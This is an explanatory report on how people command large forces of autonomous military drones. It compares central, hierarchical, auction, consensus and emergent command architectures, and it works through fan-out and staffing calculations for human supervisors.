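# Human command of large autonomous military forces, and the use of simulation and wargames to choose the command architecture

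## Command, control and forces of many uncrewed machines

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon that operates in the air, on land or at sea with nobody aboard. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the American stock of drones at about 500,000 in November 2026, and Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million that year, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Most drones still need a person to steer them. Commanders would like to use them in groups of dozens or hundreds, which requires a person or software to assign tasks to each machine and a person to remain answerable for the outcome. A command architecture sets out who or what has each of these roles. Analysts compare possible architectures using mathematics, computer simulation, wargames and field trials, often before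 anyone has built the force.

### Command, control and mission command

Command is the human authority to set aims, priorities and limits, together with responsibility for the result. Control is the continuing work of assigning tasks, following progress and correcting it. Soldiers usually say the two words together, and in a platoon the difference matters little because the same lieutenant does both. It matters a lot with machines, because software can do much of the control. It can divide up a search area, detect that a machine has dropped out and send another to fill the gap, but it cannot take over command, because a program cannot be responsible for a death.

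Mission command is the military practice of giving subordinates an aim and limits and leaving the method to them. Historians usually trace it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where orders from the rear were often out of date by the time they reached the front. A superior might tell a company commander that the battalion needs a certain bridge by dawn and that artillery must not hit the village beside it, but say very little about how to take the bridge. This works because the subordinate has trained in the same army, can guess what the superior would want if the situation changed, and will have to account for the choice. An officer can give a machine an aim and limits in the same form, but testing is needed to find out whether the machine will interpret them as a trained captain would.

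A command architecture is the arrangement of who may decide what, who receives which information, and who talks to whom. For example, 100 small uncrewed aircraft might search a square of country 20 kilometres on a side. All carry cameras, 20 also carry weapons, and each watches four square kilometres if they divide the ground evenly. If one spots a vehicle that might be a rocket launcher, nobody has time to work out what to do while the vehicle drives away. The architecture must therefore already specify whether the picture goes to one person, to a team, or to neighbouring aircraft as well. It must also specify who covers the ground a second aircraft leaves when it comes over for a better look, who judges whether the vehicle is a lawful target, and who may send an armed aircraft against it. The first aircraft also needs a rule for whether to carry on, circle or go home if jamming cuts its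 link.

### Why steering each machine by hand fails

The obvious arrangement, a pilot for every aircraft, is close to how most forces work today. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the typical military drone still needs at least one trained operator directing it constantly in all but the simplest tasks. Even a very small drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. At that rate, the force of 100 would need up to 600 people.

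If each of a hundred aircraft has its own pilot, coordinating the pilots is a bigger problem than the number of people required. A hundred pilots form 4,950 possible pairs, and when one aircraft finds the vehicle it is looking for, the pilots who should react must learn of it, agree who goes and avoid colliding. They cannot do this by all talking at once, so someone has to coordinate them. Steering by hand therefore does not settle which command architecture to use, and it adds a hundred people between the commander and the machines. Each aircraft also needs a good radio link for the whole flight, because it is of little use once its pilot can no longer see or steer.

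Giving all 100 to one pilot is worse. Suppose that person looks at each camera picture for five seconds. A full round takes 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes, in which a vehicle doing 40 kilometres an hour covers about five and a half kilometres and crosses several search squares unseen. (How many machines one person can supervise without steering them is a different calculation, with a research literature of its own.)

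Planners can avoid the labour by programming every route in advance. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the commentator Artem Veselov calls a hundred drones launched this way a large salvo, and uses "swarm" for machines that exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A salvo needs few people once it is in the air, but it cannot respond to what one of its drones finds. A force that must search and react with a small crew has to hand part of the control to software, whether the software runs on one central node, on intermediate leaders or on the individual machines.

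### Practice in late 2026

The best combat evidence comes from Ukraine, where the groups are small. A system from the software company Swarmer typically runs one scout drone and two bombers. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which of them releases its bombs and when. A Ukrainian officer described this to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the officer had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and knew of other units that had flown eight. Swarmer has tested it with up to 25.

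By the officer's account, a mission with three drones takes a planner, a navigator and a drone operator, where it would otherwise take nine people. That is a third of the crew but still uses one person per drone, a smaller saving than the word "swarm" suggests. The Economist's article describes a single operator controlling all three drones, which fits the officer's account if the article leaves out the planner and the navigator. A crew of three might well manage more than three drones, but these missions don't show how many people 100 machines would need.

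In August, Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns one pilot to a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described daily use of group control to carry supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes that keep the drones apart, and they fly without satellite navigation until the operator takes manual control of each one for the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. However, the ministry is promoting the technology, and other changes that month, such as more drones or better weather, could have contributed to the increase. The ministry's report does establish that soldiers rely on the method in routine work.

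These systems already divide decisions between operators and machines in different ways. With Swarmer's software, the drones choose the moment of release. With Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering also covered in the Economist's article, the drones navigate to an area on their own and orbit there until the operator, who has identified the targets, tells them to strike. The cargo drones return to manual control at the end. So even with three or five machines, more than one architecture is in use, and engineers and units have had to choose between them.

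Russia has relied on numbers, with hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones in its raids, but Veselov finds no public evidence that these aircraft redistribute targets in flight. They generally follow routes that planners assigned. In August 2026 Veselov judged that neither side had fielded autonomous swarms at scale. There is weak evidence for one possible exception. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and the Economist suggests only that swarms may have played a part.

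Larger coordinated groups appear in demonstrations and in claims, the largest being China's Atlas. Footage that the state broadcaster CCTV aired on 25 March 2026 showed a Swarm-2 vehicle, which reportedly launches 48 fixed-wing drones, and a separate command vehicle from which one person reportedly manages up to 96. In the test, the system had to pick out a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and attack it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts. Even if every figure is right, a test on a prepared range doesn't show how the system would perform with its own command vehicle under attack or its radio jammed. A Pentagon video from January 2026, in which several small drones hit operator-selected targets in quick succession, has the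 same limitation. Aerial light shows are even weaker evidence because they use pre-programmed routes and central control, as TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* notes.

The main American effort on the control problem is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a prize competition worth up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, opened it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to the Replicator initiative. The competition grew out of disappointment with Replicator, which set out to buy thousands of drones quickly but missed a key August goal. Defense One (2026) interpreted the new programme as a shift from buying in bulk to commanding mixed groups from different makers. An orchestrator is software that sits between a person and a fleet. The person speaks,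 types or uses touch controls, and the software turns the request into detailed commands for each vehicle. According to NextGen Defense, it must run on existing vehicles with little modification and keep working without satellite navigation, communications or cloud data.

In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit reports that Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A mission-command order takes nearly the same form. Donovan also wanted the human, as "ethical decision maker", to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. This requirement is arguably harder to meet, because a fluent translation of an order into a hundred sets of commands can be wrong in ways that the person who gave the order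 cannot easily see.

Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out when they fail one. Evaluators test entries live and consider whether they reduce the operator's workload, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but it will publish results only when the competition ends. There are no public figures yet on how many vehicles one operator handled, or how well.

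On 29 June 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration), created a new office to buy uncrewed systems, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. It covers smaller drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and swarming software. Large existing programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, stay with the services, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), lets the office set and enforce technical standards, including those for the messages people and machines use to pass commands. It also states that the office's power to direct other organisations "does not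 extend to the operational employment of military forces". The office's standards will still help determine which machines can communicate with each other, and so which command architectures a commander can choose from.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which would train and equip forces around these machines, is still only a plan. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, with a four-star officer to lead it and an interim effort called Project Agincourt to prepare for it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The target date is 1 October 2027. The commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous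 Warfare* quotes the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts.

### Why the study starts with models

Exercises and combat involve real machines and real people, and every architecture should be tested in exercises before it is used in war. But both are slow ways to choose among architectures, and they yield few observations. Comparing four architectures for the force of 100 aircraft, at three levels of jamming and three levels of loss, means testing 36 combinations. Thirty repetitions of each, a modest number when chance plays a large part, would take 1,080 flights of the whole force. A computer can run a simple model that many times in an afternoon.

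Wars are rare and make poor experiments, because an army fights a given battle with one command architecture and never learns how another would have done. The next opponent will have different jammers and will have studied the last war too. Nothing in the public record of combat in Ukraine clearly shows 100 machines coordinating among themselves, so there is little experience with forces of that size.

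The worst flaws can also stay hidden until somebody attacks. The Economist's article gives an example in Russia's V2U attack drone. The colour of each drone's wings marks its place in an order. The first drone takes the most important target, the second takes the next, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. The rule needs no radio and works while every drone can see its predecessor. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn, and its followers may move up with it. A trial in clear air with no losses might never reveal this flaw. More generally, a flaw that appears in one mission out of fifty has about an 82% chance of not appearing in ten independent trials (0.98 to the tenth power). In a simulation, the analyst can shoot down the leading drone in every run to test how the others respond.

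The price is that a model contains only what somebody thought to put in it. Analysts therefore use several tools, which answer different questions about the same force:

- A mathematical model reduces the force to a few equations, and can answer how a quantity such as the delay before a supervisor looks at a report grows with the number of machines.
- An agent-based simulation gives each of the 100 aircraft its own rules and lets the overall result emerge from them, which can answer how much of the area goes unsearched when a third of the links fail.
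- A wargame puts people in the commanders' seats against a thinking opponent, and can answer what they do with an architecture, including whether they trust it and what they forget to ask.
- A live trial flies real machines over real ground, and can answer whether the radios, the software and the tired operators behave as the other three tools assumed.

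## The command architectures to choose between

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four command architectures, from the most to the least centralised: a central planner that tasks every machine, a hierarchy of squad leaders, coordination by consensus through votes or auctions, and emergent coordination, in which machines only react to one another. Auctions work differently enough from other kinds of consensus to count as a fifth architecture.

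The architectures are easiest to tell apart if they all start from the same order. Suppose the commander of the 100 aircraft orders them to search the 20-kilometre square for rocket launchers, stay west of a river, and release no weapon until the commander has approved the target.

### Central assignment

An operator enters the order at a ground station, and the software there divides the square into 100 search areas. Each aircraft reports its position, its fuel and anything its camera has picked up. The software combines the reports, works out what each aircraft should do next, sends the instructions and starts again. If aircraft 37 reports a possible launcher, the software might send aircraft 52 for a second look, divide 52's search area among neighbouring aircraft and show the commander both pictures.

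A planner with information about every machine and job can find assignments that a machine considering only its own travel would miss. Suppose a straight road has aircraft B at kilometre 0, one job at kilometre 3, aircraft A at kilometre 5 and another job at kilometre 8. A's nearest job is the one at kilometre 3. If A takes it, B has to fly 8 kilometres to the other job, and the two aircraft fly 10 kilometres in total. If B takes the job at kilometre 3 and A takes the one at kilometre 8, they fly 6 kilometres in total.

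Central assignment is also the most predictable of the five, because one program sets every path. The physicist Gábor Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone swarms: is the future centralized or decentralized?*, adds that the drones can be simple and cheap, since they don't have to communicate with each other or make complicated decisions. A person can step in easily, because every instruction comes from one place and the software can hold a task until somebody approves it.

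An aircraft that loses its link drops out of the plan, though it can still follow a standing rule such as finishing its last task and flying home. If the ground station is lost, none of the 100 aircraft can receive new instructions. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) proposes backup command nodes that take over automatically, and a mesh network, in which aircraft relay each other's messages so that there is more than one path. The backup nodes would help if the station broke down or was destroyed, but they would help much less against jamming over the whole square, which could cut the aircraft off from every station at once.

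### A hierarchy of group leaders

Hierarchical control puts leaders between the centre and the machines. The centre splits the square into ten strips of 40 square kilometres and gives each strip to a leader, along with the limits in the order. The leader may be one of the 100 aircraft or a person at a screen. The leader assigns tasks to nine other aircraft, collects their reports and sends a summary to the centre. When aircraft 37 finds its possible launcher, the leader arranges the second look and contacts the centre only if that look confirms the find.

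Summaries save the centre work, but they leave out details. If three leaders each see one truck and judge it not worth reporting, nobody recognises that the trucks form a convoy.

Losing a leader leaves nine aircraft without direction until another takes over, so the force needs a rule of succession. Losing the centre does less harm at first because the groups go on searching. However, nobody can then move aircraft from a quiet strip to a busy one, and when a vehicle drives across a boundary, one leader may lose track of it before the next detects it. The commander can predict which group will be where, but not which aircraft will fly which leg. People can step in at either level. Scharre suggests dividing the human work, with one person monitoring the health of the force's vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force.

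### Auctions

In an auction, the station posts tasks instead of assigning them. Each aircraft uses its own position, fuel and equipment to calculate a score for how well it could do a task, and sends that score as its bid. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that the highest bid wins. If one node collects all the bids, the auction is close to central assignment, except that the aircraft do most of the arithmetic and the node needs only one number from each.

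An auction can also run without an auctioneer. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each aircraft builds an ordered list of tasks, adding whichever one is worth most given the route so far. It then exchanges lists of the best known bids with its neighbours. An aircraft that learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks gives up that task and everything later in its list, because the value of those later tasks depended on the route. It then refills its list, and the exchange continues until no aircraft has a reason to change its tasks. Another version uses timestamps to settle conflicts when messages arrive at irregular times.

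Auction results are usually good but not the best possible. On the road with two jobs, a simple auction gives the near job to A, the highest bidder, and leaves B with the 8-kilometre flight. *CC-OPI* (2026), which proposes a method for drones with poor communications, describes such auctions as near-optimal while messages get through, but much worse once communication falls below a certain level.

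When the network splits, aircraft on each side keep bidding from out-of-date lists. Two may take the same task, or an urgent task may go unassigned. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) cites earlier studies that found both faults when messages went missing and when the number of machines and tasks grew. A dead aircraft causes a similar problem, since its tasks look taken until the others notice that it has stopped sending messages. Duplication wastes fuel in a search, and with armed aircraft it could mean two attacks on one vehicle.

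A person can influence an auction by changing what each task is worth, by barring some aircraft from bidding, or by confirming the winner before it acts. The values are hard to set because if a second look is worth far more than searching, too many aircraft will leave their search areas to bid for second looks. An analyst who has all the bids can work out why an aircraft won, but predicting the winner requires knowing where every aircraft will be.

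### Consensus

Machines can also agree on the facts first and plan afterwards, instead of bidding and then agreeing on who won. Each aircraft carries its own copy of the central planner. If all 100 copies start from the same picture of the situation, they produce the same plan, and each aircraft can read off its own task. The difficulty is making sure they all have the same picture.

One standard method is repeated averaging. In each round, a machine moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours by a fixed fraction of the difference:

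new estimate = old estimate + fraction × sum of (neighbour's estimate − old estimate)

For example, three aircraft in a row might place the same vehicle at 0, 3 and 9 kilometres along a road. The middle aircraft receives estimates from both of the others, which receive only the middle one's. With a fraction of one third, the estimates are 1, 4 and 7 kilometres after one round, and 2, 4 and 6 after two. After ten rounds, all three are within 100 metres of the 4-kilometre average. But if each round takes two seconds, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved more than 200 metres by then.

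The averaging also gives a bad figure the same weight as a good one. If the third aircraft has a faulty receiver and keeps reporting 9 whatever it is sent, the others will end up at 9 too.

The process can continue after any single loss, and it works over many shapes of network. Auctions cope better when the machines' pictures differ, according to *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods have trouble when the network splits in two, because each half settles on its own picture and makes a plan that may ignore the other half. An observer with the same picture as the aircraft could predict the plan exactly, but the aircraft have no common picture during the rounds of averaging. A person can enter a new limit through any aircraft within reach and let it spread. Approving the whole plan is harder, because there are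 100 copies of it and no obvious moment when they are final.

### Emergent coordination

Some forces could do without a plan. Each aircraft follows a few rules for responding to its surroundings, and the group's behaviour results from them. In *Designing for Doctrine*, the US Air Force engineer Thomas Enloe recommends starting with Craig Reynolds's model of flocking birds, in which each simulated bird avoids collisions, adjusts its velocity to the others and stays near them.

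A search needs other rules, such as flying towards ground that no aircraft seems to be covering and turning towards a suspicious vehicle unless two aircraft are already circling it. The wording matters a lot because, without the limit of two, every aircraft that saw the others circling might join them and leave the rest of the square unsearched.

These rules may not need radio. Machines can watch one another, as birds do, or respond to changes others make in the environment, as termites do. Scharre points out that such a swarm has no direct communication to jam. Russia's V2U drones, with their colour-coded wings, work partly this way. Losing one machine usually matters little, although the V2U rule is an exception.

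Emergent behaviour is the hardest to predict. Vásárhelyi's team has flown 50 to 100 real quadcopters in flocking and dense-traffic experiments and simulated up to 5,000, but Vásárhelyi calls scaling such systems one of the hardest problems because the interactions can become chaotic.

A person can adjust the rules before take-off or, if there is a link, broadcast new settings. Scharre's example is a map of simulated scents that attracts aircraft to targets and repels them from threats. Emergent coordination could run the search, but the commander's order also said to release no weapon without approval, so any armed aircraft would need a link to a person before it could attack.

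Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think that active human involvement is virtually impossible in any form of decentralised control, which leaves people to set limits in advance and review results afterwards. That seems too strong for auctions and consensus, because their networks can carry a request to a person and return the answer, but it is about right for a swarm whose members don't exchange messages.

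### How many messages each arrangement needs

The traffic can be compared by counting one message whenever one node sends something to one other node.

| Arrangement for 100 aircraft | Messages in total | Messages at the busiest node |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 200 per cycle | 200 |
| One centre and ten group leaders | 200 per cycle | 20 |
| Every aircraft to every other | 9,900 per round | 198 |
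| Every aircraft to six neighbours | 600 per round | 12 |

A single centre commanding 100 aircraft receives 100 reports and sends 100 orders. If ten of the aircraft act as leaders, the other 90 exchange 180 messages with them, and the leaders exchange 20 with the centre. Each leader handles 18 messages with its nine followers and two with the centre. The total is still 200 messages, but neither the centre nor any leader handles more than 20, so the centre is no longer a bottleneck.

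All-to-all exchange spreads the centre's overload to every aircraft instead of relieving it. In a force of 100, each aircraft sends 99 messages and receives 99, which makes it about as busy as the single centre was. Message traffic also grows fastest under this arrangement. Doubling the force to 200 doubles the single centre's load from 200 messages to 400, while the all-to-all total rises from 9,900 to 39,800.

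When each aircraft talks only to its six neighbours, a round takes about 600 messages, but a decision can take many rounds. If the aircraft fly in ten staggered rows of ten, information from one corner can need 14 rounds to reach the opposite one. That takes somewhat fewer than 8,400 messages, because aircraft at the edges have fewer neighbours. Choosing a nearby aircraft for a second look might take only one or two rounds. Exchange between neighbours is therefore efficient for local decisions but saves few messages when the whole force must agree.

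These counts give a video clip and a one-number bid equal weight, which understates the communication that central planning needs. Scharre notes that central planning uses more bandwidth because data must travel to the planner and instructions must travel back. The counts also ignore that one radio transmission can reach several neighbours. Drones often use such broadcasts, but Vásárhelyi points out that they get no acknowledgement and must infer whether their neighbours received the message.

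### The command-and-control approach space

Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, describe arrangements like these on three dimensions, which they worked out with a NATO research group. The dimensions are the allocation of decision rights (who can make a choice that others accept as authoritative), the patterns of interaction (who deals with whom) and the distribution of information (who has access to what). Together they form a cube called the approach space. A traditional military hierarchy sits near one corner. What they call an edge organisation, in which decision rights, contacts and information are spread widely, sits near the opposite corner.

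| Architecture | Decision rights over tasks | Patterns of interaction | Distribution of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | One node | Each aircraft with the centre | Everything at the centre |
| Hierarchy | The centre and ten leaders | Up and down the chain | Detail with leaders, summaries at the centre |
| Auction | Shared among bidders under a common rule | With an auctioneer or with neighbours | Winning bids spread, other details stay local |
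| Consensus | All aircraft jointly | Between neighbours, over many rounds | Nearly the same picture everywhere |
| Emergent coordination | Each aircraft for itself | Little or no direct exchange | Only what each aircraft can sense |

Consensus comes closest to the edge corner of the cube. Emergent coordination lies in a different part of the cube because, although it spreads decision rights just as widely, it involves hardly any exchange or shared information. People call both decentralised, which obscures most of the difference between them.

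Alberts and Hayes acknowledge that the dimensions are not independent. Decision rights affect who interacts, and the two together largely determine who gets the information. An organisation occupies a region of the cube rather than a point, because it may run intelligence one way and logistics another. In the force of 100, each aircraft might choose its own flight path while one officer keeps the right to approve targets. However, Alberts and Hayes were describing organisations of people, and machines, unlike people, cannot be held accountable for the decisions they are given.

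Alberts, Bernier and colleagues (2013) quantified the dimensions in *C2 Approaches* ("C2" is short for command and control). In one set of experiments, they measured decision rights as the share of individuals who exercised them, and information as the average share of the available facts that an individual received. They based interaction on the square root of the number of exchanges, scaled against the largest number observed. If the centre and the 100 aircraft all count as individuals, the decision-rights measure is about 0.01 for central assignment, 0.11 for the hierarchy and 0.99 for consensus.

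The same experiments showed that the way a team shares information can differ from its design. Simulated teams had to pool facts to work out who, what, when and where. Teams that shared facts only through websites never spread them as widely as intended. Teams whose members also sent facts directly to each other almost always spread them more widely than intended, and in the most connected teams the extra traffic could overload inboxes and the network. An organisation chart is therefore weak evidence of the architecture a force will actually have, especially if jamming affects who can talk to whom.

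Alberts and Hayes expect the right region to depend on how fast the situation changes, how familiar it is and how well informed the force is. Slow, familiar problems suit central control because there is time to optimise. But a force can misjudge how familiar a problem is. In the late 1930s, France thought it understood how a German attack would go and relied on the Maginot Line.

### Drone shows as evidence

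Vásárhelyi reports that most scientists expected large drone swarms to organise themselves like bees, but the largest real ones turned out to be centrally controlled. His own career went the same way. He and his colleagues believed decentralisation was the only future for swarms and founded a company in 2015 to sell it, but there was no demand for it. The company moved into drone shows and now develops software to run them.

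He attributes the result to predictability, easier certification, cheaper drones and operators' reluctance to give up control. Central systems already fly several thousand drones at once with centimetre-level navigation. He has a commercial interest in central control, but he also spent decades working on decentralised control. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, agree that swarm robotics has yet to find widespread commercial use. They mainly blame a lack of affordable, robust robots and too narrow an idea of what swarm robotics is. If they are right, the market has not really tested decentralised control yet.

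Vásárhelyi's argument also depends partly on his definition, which counts a system as central if a ground station prepares the flight beforehand or adapts it on the way. A pre-programmed salvo is therefore in the same class as a force that a centre re-tasks every few seconds, although the two respond very differently to a surprise. He mentions military operations alongside drone shows but gives no military example.

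Drone shows establish that one centre can coordinate thousands of machines in good conditions, so numbers alone don't rule out central assignment for 100 aircraft. It is much less clear that this applies in war. A show's planners know every position in advance, but the search force doesn't know where the launcher is. Shows also have a clear site, good satellite navigation and no jamming. Losing a drone matters less in a show, where it removes one point of light, than in the search, where it leaves four square kilometres unwatched. Enloe objects that the show model needs a specific order for every drone and fails in a force that should act on a general aim.

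UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, mentions a 2017 Chinese display of 1,108 drones that allegedly had "independent thought". A spectator cannot see whether such drones are following a central controller, flying fixed routes or coordinating among themselves. In wartime, these three kinds of force would behave very differently from one another under jamming.

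### Central command with distributed execution

A force can use different architectures for different decisions. According to UNIDIR, experts on swarms generally separate command from control, much as military doctrine does, and command can be central while control is distributed. India's armed forces have a similar principle for people, "centralised intent and decentralized execution". JAPCC (2026), from a NATO centre for air power, describes a 2025 exercise, Steadfast Duel, in which the alliance practised distributed command.

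For the 100 aircraft, the commander could set the area and keep the right to approve targets. Central software could divide the square among ten leaders, and each group could hold an auction to choose which aircraft takes a second look. Each aircraft would avoid collisions by its own local rule, because central control would be too slow. Two aircraft heading towards each other, each flying at 100 kilometres an hour, close a gap of 100 metres in under two seconds.

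Vásárhelyi also recommends a hybrid. He would keep control central except where distributing it has a clear benefit, such as in last-minute collision avoidance, local conflicts or tasks that require drones to adapt to each other. Scharre describes strategy-game researchers who used separate software agents for squad tactics, for moving several squads and for overall strategy. Any of those levels could have had a different architecture, or a person in charge.

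Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich prefer central control and report that, with redundant nodes and a mesh network, it does better than the alternatives on every measure. In their table, however, even with those additions it gets only "medium" for fault tolerance and communication robustness, while decentralised and hybrid systems get "high" for both. Hybrids do worse on predictability and on integrating people. The ratings are judgements from earlier literature, not new measurements. The central system they recommend also lets individual machines make decisions within broad limits, so it is already partly distributed, and they disagree with Vásárhelyi less than the labels suggest.

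Layers create new problems when they conflict. A group leader may send an aircraft through a gap while the aircraft's collision-avoidance rule keeps turning it back. The aircraft will then seem to the supervisor to be ignoring an order. Designers have to decide which layer takes priority, and the supervisor has to know what they decided.

### When command follows the links that work

The arrangements described so far assume a planned network that mostly works. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expect opponents to cut links often. They propose that commanders control the forces they can currently reach, an approach they call context-centric command, control and communications. Armed forces usually do the reverse, deciding who commands whom and then trying to build communications to match.

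The commander enters the tasks and an estimate of the opposing force. Software finds the units that are in contact, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. Those units respond with their position, condition and abilities, in effect bidding for the work. The software proposes one or more courses of action, naming the units, movements and tactics for each task. The commander accepts one, or changes the tasks and runs the process again. (The authors tried a simplified version with players in wargames.)

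Suppose jamming divides the 100 aircraft so that one lieutenant can reach 60, another can reach 30, and 10 are cut off from everyone. The software would form a cell under each lieutenant. It would keep closely related tasks in the same cell, because two officers who cannot talk might set conflicting priorities. The cells would exchange data whenever a link reopened and estimate each other's movements in between.

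This avoids plans that depend on orders nobody can deliver, which seems an advantage over a fixed hierarchy. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that units may move, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander is reviewing the options. They also expect junior officers without a planning staff to rely heavily on the software. They say the benefits were largely theoretical before their wargames.

The ten isolated aircraft are a harder case. Under the study's approach, a commander's force would exclude units that are too hard to reach, and units with a task would be expected to carry on independently. Some of the ten may be armed, and their only command is whatever limits they were given before takeoff. If the commander who reserved the right to approve targets is now out of reach, nobody can approve an attack unless the lieutenants already hold that authority. One lieutenant may also have gone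 from supervising 20 aircraft to 60 in a minute. The software is meant to keep each officer's share manageable, but it can do so only if somebody has worked out how many aircraft one person can supervise.

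## How many machines one person can supervise

When jamming raises the number of aircraft a lieutenant supervises from 20 to 60, whether the lieutenant can cope depends mainly on how often each aircraft needs attention and for how long. Planners can estimate this load before anyone builds a simulation. Suppose each aircraft needs a decision every 20 minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds. Twenty aircraft together send one request a minute, which keeps the lieutenant busy half the time. Sixty send three a minute, but the lieutenant can answer only two. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting and the queue is still growing.

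### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) traces the measure to a 2003 proposal by Olsen and Goodrich. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to set it going again.

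Suppose a supervisor spends 30 seconds on one aircraft, which can then work alone for ten minutes. In those ten minutes the supervisor can spend 30 seconds on each of 20 other aircraft, and will get back to the first just as it needs attention again. The supervisor can therefore handle 21 aircraft, the 20 and the original one:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 41. Designers can therefore make machines more self-reliant or make orders quicker to give. In earlier experiments that Taranta and colleagues cite, one operator could command eight to twelve robots. With interactions of 30 seconds, that corresponds to neglect times of only three and a half to five and a half minutes.

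The formula assumes that the supervisor starts on each machine immediately, but people lose time between machines. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to find an aircraft on the map and remember what it was doing, those seconds are as unavailable for other work as the interaction itself. This waiting time therefore belongs in the same place in the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

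In the example, 20 seconds of waiting cuts the fan-out from 21 to 13.

A machine may also wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another one. This wait takes up none of the supervisor's time, so adding it to the interaction time would overstate the workload. While it waits, the machine performs badly or does nothing. It can avoid this by requesting help early, but then the supervisor can't leave it alone for as long. If an aircraft that can work alone for ten minutes has to request help two minutes before it needs it, its usable neglect time is eight minutes and the fan-out falls from 21 to 17.

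An aircraft's neglect time varies with its surroundings. One that can search farmland alone for ten minutes might need help after one minute over a town. The formula suits identical machines doing separate jobs. When the jobs are connected, the operator's work per machine can rise as machines are added. Taranta and colleagues repeat an example of two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

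The fan-out formula is least reliable when a person tasks machines as a group. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to order 20 aircraft to search a strip of ground, the interaction time is 1.5 seconds per aircraft. With a neglect time of ten minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 401, which is not credible. The same order would take 30 seconds for 200 aircraft, so the time spent giving orders no longer limits how many one person can supervise. The limit now comes from whatever still reaches the supervisor one machine at a time, such as faults, doubtful sightings and requests to attack. If each of the 401 aircraft sent one of these every 20 minutes, the supervisor would receive about 20 every minute.

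### Staffing a force of 200

It is safer to estimate supervisors' workload by counting requests than by counting machines. Suppose 200 machines each need a decision every 20 minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds. Ten requests arrive every minute, creating five minutes of human work. Five people, each supervising 40 machines, could just keep up if they never paused and the requests arrived perfectly evenly.

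Nobody can stay fully busy for long, so a planner might aim to keep people busy 70% of the time. Five divided by 0.7 is a little over seven, so the planner would need eight people, each supervising 25 machines. They would be busy about 63% of the time.

Ten requests a minute is only an average, and requests in war tend to arrive together because many machines are reacting to the same event. Suppose a radio link reopens after an outage and 60 aircraft each send one stored request at once, on top of the usual ten a minute. Eight people can answer 16 requests a minute, so the backlog shrinks by six a minute and takes ten minutes to clear.

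| People | Share of time busy before the burst | Time to clear 60 extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Never |
| 6 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 63% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |

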